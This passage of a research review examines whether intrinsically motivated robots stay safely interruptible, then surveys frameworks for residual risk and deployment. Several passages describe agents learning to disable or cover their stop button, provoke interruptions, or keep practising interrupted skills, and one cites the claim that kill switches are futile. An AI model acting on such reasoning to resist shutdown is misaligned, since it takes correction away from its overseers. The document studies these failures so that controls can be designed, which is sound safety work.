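A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose going outside earns no immediate reward, the best action there is worth 10, standing still there is worth 2, and γ is 0.9. Under Q-learning, going outside is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, however often someone makes the robot stand still. Under Sarsa, if someone does so half the time, going outside is worth 0.9 × (5 + 1) = 5.4. If staying indoors is worth 7, the Sarsa robot stays in and the Q-learning robot goes out.

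Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that policy-gradient methods have the same weakness as unmodified Sarsa. These methods are common in training language models, so designers can't assume that a modern agent is safely interruptible.

### What the proof requires

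The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. If interruptions always succeeded, they could prevent this, so θ, the probability that an interruption succeeds, has to start below 1 and rise gradually. One permitted choice is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the button fails half the time on the first visit, 5 per cent of the time on the hundredth and 0.5 per cent on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, notes that its settings converge very slowly because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

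Few people would accept a household robot whose emergency stop button sometimes fails by design. An engineer would probably make the button work every time and give up the guarantee about learning.

The proof also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues drop. This assumption doesn't hold in a kitchen with a breakable jar.

### When the reward is the agent's own learning

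Orseau and Armstrong assume that people have designed a correct reward and that the agent reads it from each observation. Intrinsic rewards also depend on the agent's history, and interruptions change that history.

Suppose a robot earns a novelty reward of 1/N(s), where N(s) is the number of times it has visited state s, including the current visit, and a person usually stops it before it opens the medicine cupboard. The robot earns 0.01 for its next visit to a shelf it has visited 99 times, but 0.5 for opening the cupboard, which it has opened once. Without interruptions, it would have opened the cupboard more often, and the reward would soon have fallen. Q-learning keeps the robot from learning to avoid the person, but it doesn't correct for the novelty that the interruptions preserve, so the person may have to keep stopping it.

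A robot rewarded for prediction error might instead seek interruptions. If the stop signal only replaces the robot's action, its forward model can learn to predict what happens next, and the error shrinks. But if a person walks over and lifts the robot up, each interruption looks slightly different and keeps producing errors, so the robot may learn to provoke them. For an agent rewarded for empowerment, interruptions can lower the reward itself, as the earlier calculation with an off switch showed. An agent using Q-learning would then correctly learn that disabling the switch increases its reward.

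Interruptions can also distort goal selection. The rule in *CURIOUS* assigns more practice to skills that are getting worse, as well as to those that are improving. If a robot opens jars successfully 60 per cent of the time and a person starts stopping half of its attempts, its measured success falls to 30 per cent. If its success with blocks has meanwhile risen by 10 points, jars will get three-quarters of the practice assigned by this rule. The more the person interferes with a skill, the more the robot practises it, at least until the success rate settles. Designers could exclude interrupted attempts from the count, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias.

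The proof also applies to one fixed reward as training continues indefinitely, whereas an autotelic agent may practise a goal a few hundred times and move on. Safe interruptibility only prevents the agent from learning to resist interruption as a side effect of pursuing another goal. If its goal generator proposed "keep the stop button covered", a Q-learning agent would become good at covering the button.

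The guarantee therefore doesn't apply as it stands to agents with an intrinsic reward, and no published experiment appears to have tested safe interruptibility on one. Some of the engineering advice still applies, such as replacing the agent's actions instead of physically moving it. Designers would also need to keep interruptions from affecting novelty counts and success rates, and to prevent the agent from setting goals that involve the stop button.

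### Acceptable misalignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the assumption that some failures will get past every safeguard. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible, because people disagree about who should choose the values and which ones to include, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to teach a robot all their exceptions. The purpose framework tries to match a robot's desires to what its user wants. Van Lier and colleagues ask what should happen when some mismatch remains.

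They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so designers use soft ground and low platforms. The risk left after such precautions is called residual risk. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge it acceptable, but doesn't fully settle how. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions:

- It must be limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether they are vulnerable, whether anyone can undo it, and whether small risks add up.
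- It must be justified. A small risk may still be unfair if it falls entirely on people who had no real choice or have no way to seek compensation.
- The judgement must be open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe can burn children in a hotter climate.

Small risks matter especially for a robot that keeps learning, because each new skill adds to the total. If it learns 200 skills and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in a year, the yearly risk in one home is about 2 per cent. In 100,000 homes, that means about 2,000 injuries a year, even though each skill might look acceptable by itself.

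The framework introduces a robot in four stages. Van Lier and colleagues don't work through a household robot in detail, but the stages would apply roughly as follows to one that teaches itself kitchen skills.

In system alignment, engineers test whether the robot works reliably and copes with faults. They also make its appearance match its abilities. If it has painted eyes but can't see behind a pan, they remove the eyes. If its arm bends in ways a human arm can't, they restrict the movement or show people what to expect. The aim is for people to anticipate how the robot might behave unpredictably, much as they do with animals. A dog owner can't foresee everything the dog will do, but knows it can reach the table and can't open a tin.

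During context alignment, a group of experts and other stakeholders considers a particular use of the robot, such as preparing food near an elderly person. They list what could go wrong, then accept the risk, reject it or ask for changes. They might require a locked medicine cupboard and a robot too weak to lift a full pan. If the robot still isn't safe enough, it goes back to the first stage.

In normative alignment, the robot enters an organisation, such as a care home. It might start in an empty kitchen, then work beside staff and only later near residents. Staff stop it from practising unwanted behaviour, such as moving walking frames out of a corridor to clear its path. The result is an "authorized envelope", the range of behaviour the robot is allowed to learn elsewhere.

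In individual alignment, the robot enters a private home and adapts to its owner within the limits already set. Some robots might require a licence, as some exotic pets do. Insurance could compensate people for harm, and a monitoring team could disable and remove a faulty robot.

These stages would probably catch many mistakes before a robot reached a private home. The envelope is harder to design because, like a purpose, it can be too narrow or too broad. An envelope that permitted "tidying" might let the robot put a walking frame in a cupboard. Van Lier and colleagues require the envelope to limit what the robot learns but don't explain how software would enforce this. Designing the envelope raises the tension between creativity and control again, but in a form that engineers could test.

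Nobody has tested the framework, and Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would supervise the stages and what laws would enforce them. The framework covers robots that discover goals to practise while people assign the overall job of learning or supply tasks later. For example, it would cover a robot that teaches itself to open jars so that it can help in a kitchen. Van Lier and colleagues regard choosing one's own final goals as a feature of full autonomy, and they exclude robots that can do this, such as one that could decide to stop helping.

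### Whether to deploy such agents

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) accepts even more residual risk than van Lier and colleagues. He argues that a generally intelligent agent needs self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning to cope with the real world, and that these abilities also let it deceive, disobey and do harm. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all three abilities. In his view, the best people can achieve is an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

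Minai expects kill switches to be "both counterproductive and futile" for huge numbers of independent agents. He would instead teach agents values in stages, as people teach children, and wants agents to find it mentally intolerable to violate or erase those values.

Minai's argument against perfect alignment is convincing, but partial control is still useful. A stop button that works on most robots is worth having, and a restaurant could use a much less autonomous waiter than the one he describes. "Almost always" may also be too weak a standard. If a robot takes 1,000 actions a day and 99.9 per cent of them are acceptable, it does something unacceptable once a day on average. Values that an agent can't bear to give up would also be hard to correct if its teachers had made a mistake. Minai recognises that even deeply learned values could fail under stress, and concludes that people must either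 live with this risk or hope that such agents never arrive.

Sheth and colleagues want people to show that oversight works before deploying open-ended agents where failures could be severe or irreversible. They would allow more freedom in art and games. They also want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. Critics might reply that this would delay useful science, or that nobody can effectively constrain such systems. Sheth and colleagues answer that early safety work preserves the benefits and makes a later overreaction less likely. Their position isn't entirely consistent, because they call for addressing the risks "before further development" but later say they don't want to constrain development broadly.

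*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues for giving agents more control over their learning, because procedures fixed by people stop working well when tasks change or agents outgrow them. It cites Voyager, a language-model agent that did better in *Minecraft* when it chose what to learn than when it followed a curriculum designed by experts. Sheth and colleagues would also allow agents more freedom in some settings, including games. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their case needs systematic studies, and they want people and agents to share control, with oversight that develops as the agents do.

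The strongest reason to wait is that people can't undo some kinds of harm. But a rule that requires complete proof of safety might keep an open-ended agent in the laboratory forever, because no finite set of tests covers everything it may later learn. Van Lier and colleagues add that some social effects appear only once people use a technology. Their staged approach is reasonable where people can contain and repair failures, as in an empty kitchen. It is weaker near children or patients, where the first failure might do permanent harm, so the case for withholding open-ended learning is stronger there. A robot in those settings could still use skills that it had learned and people had tested elsewhere.
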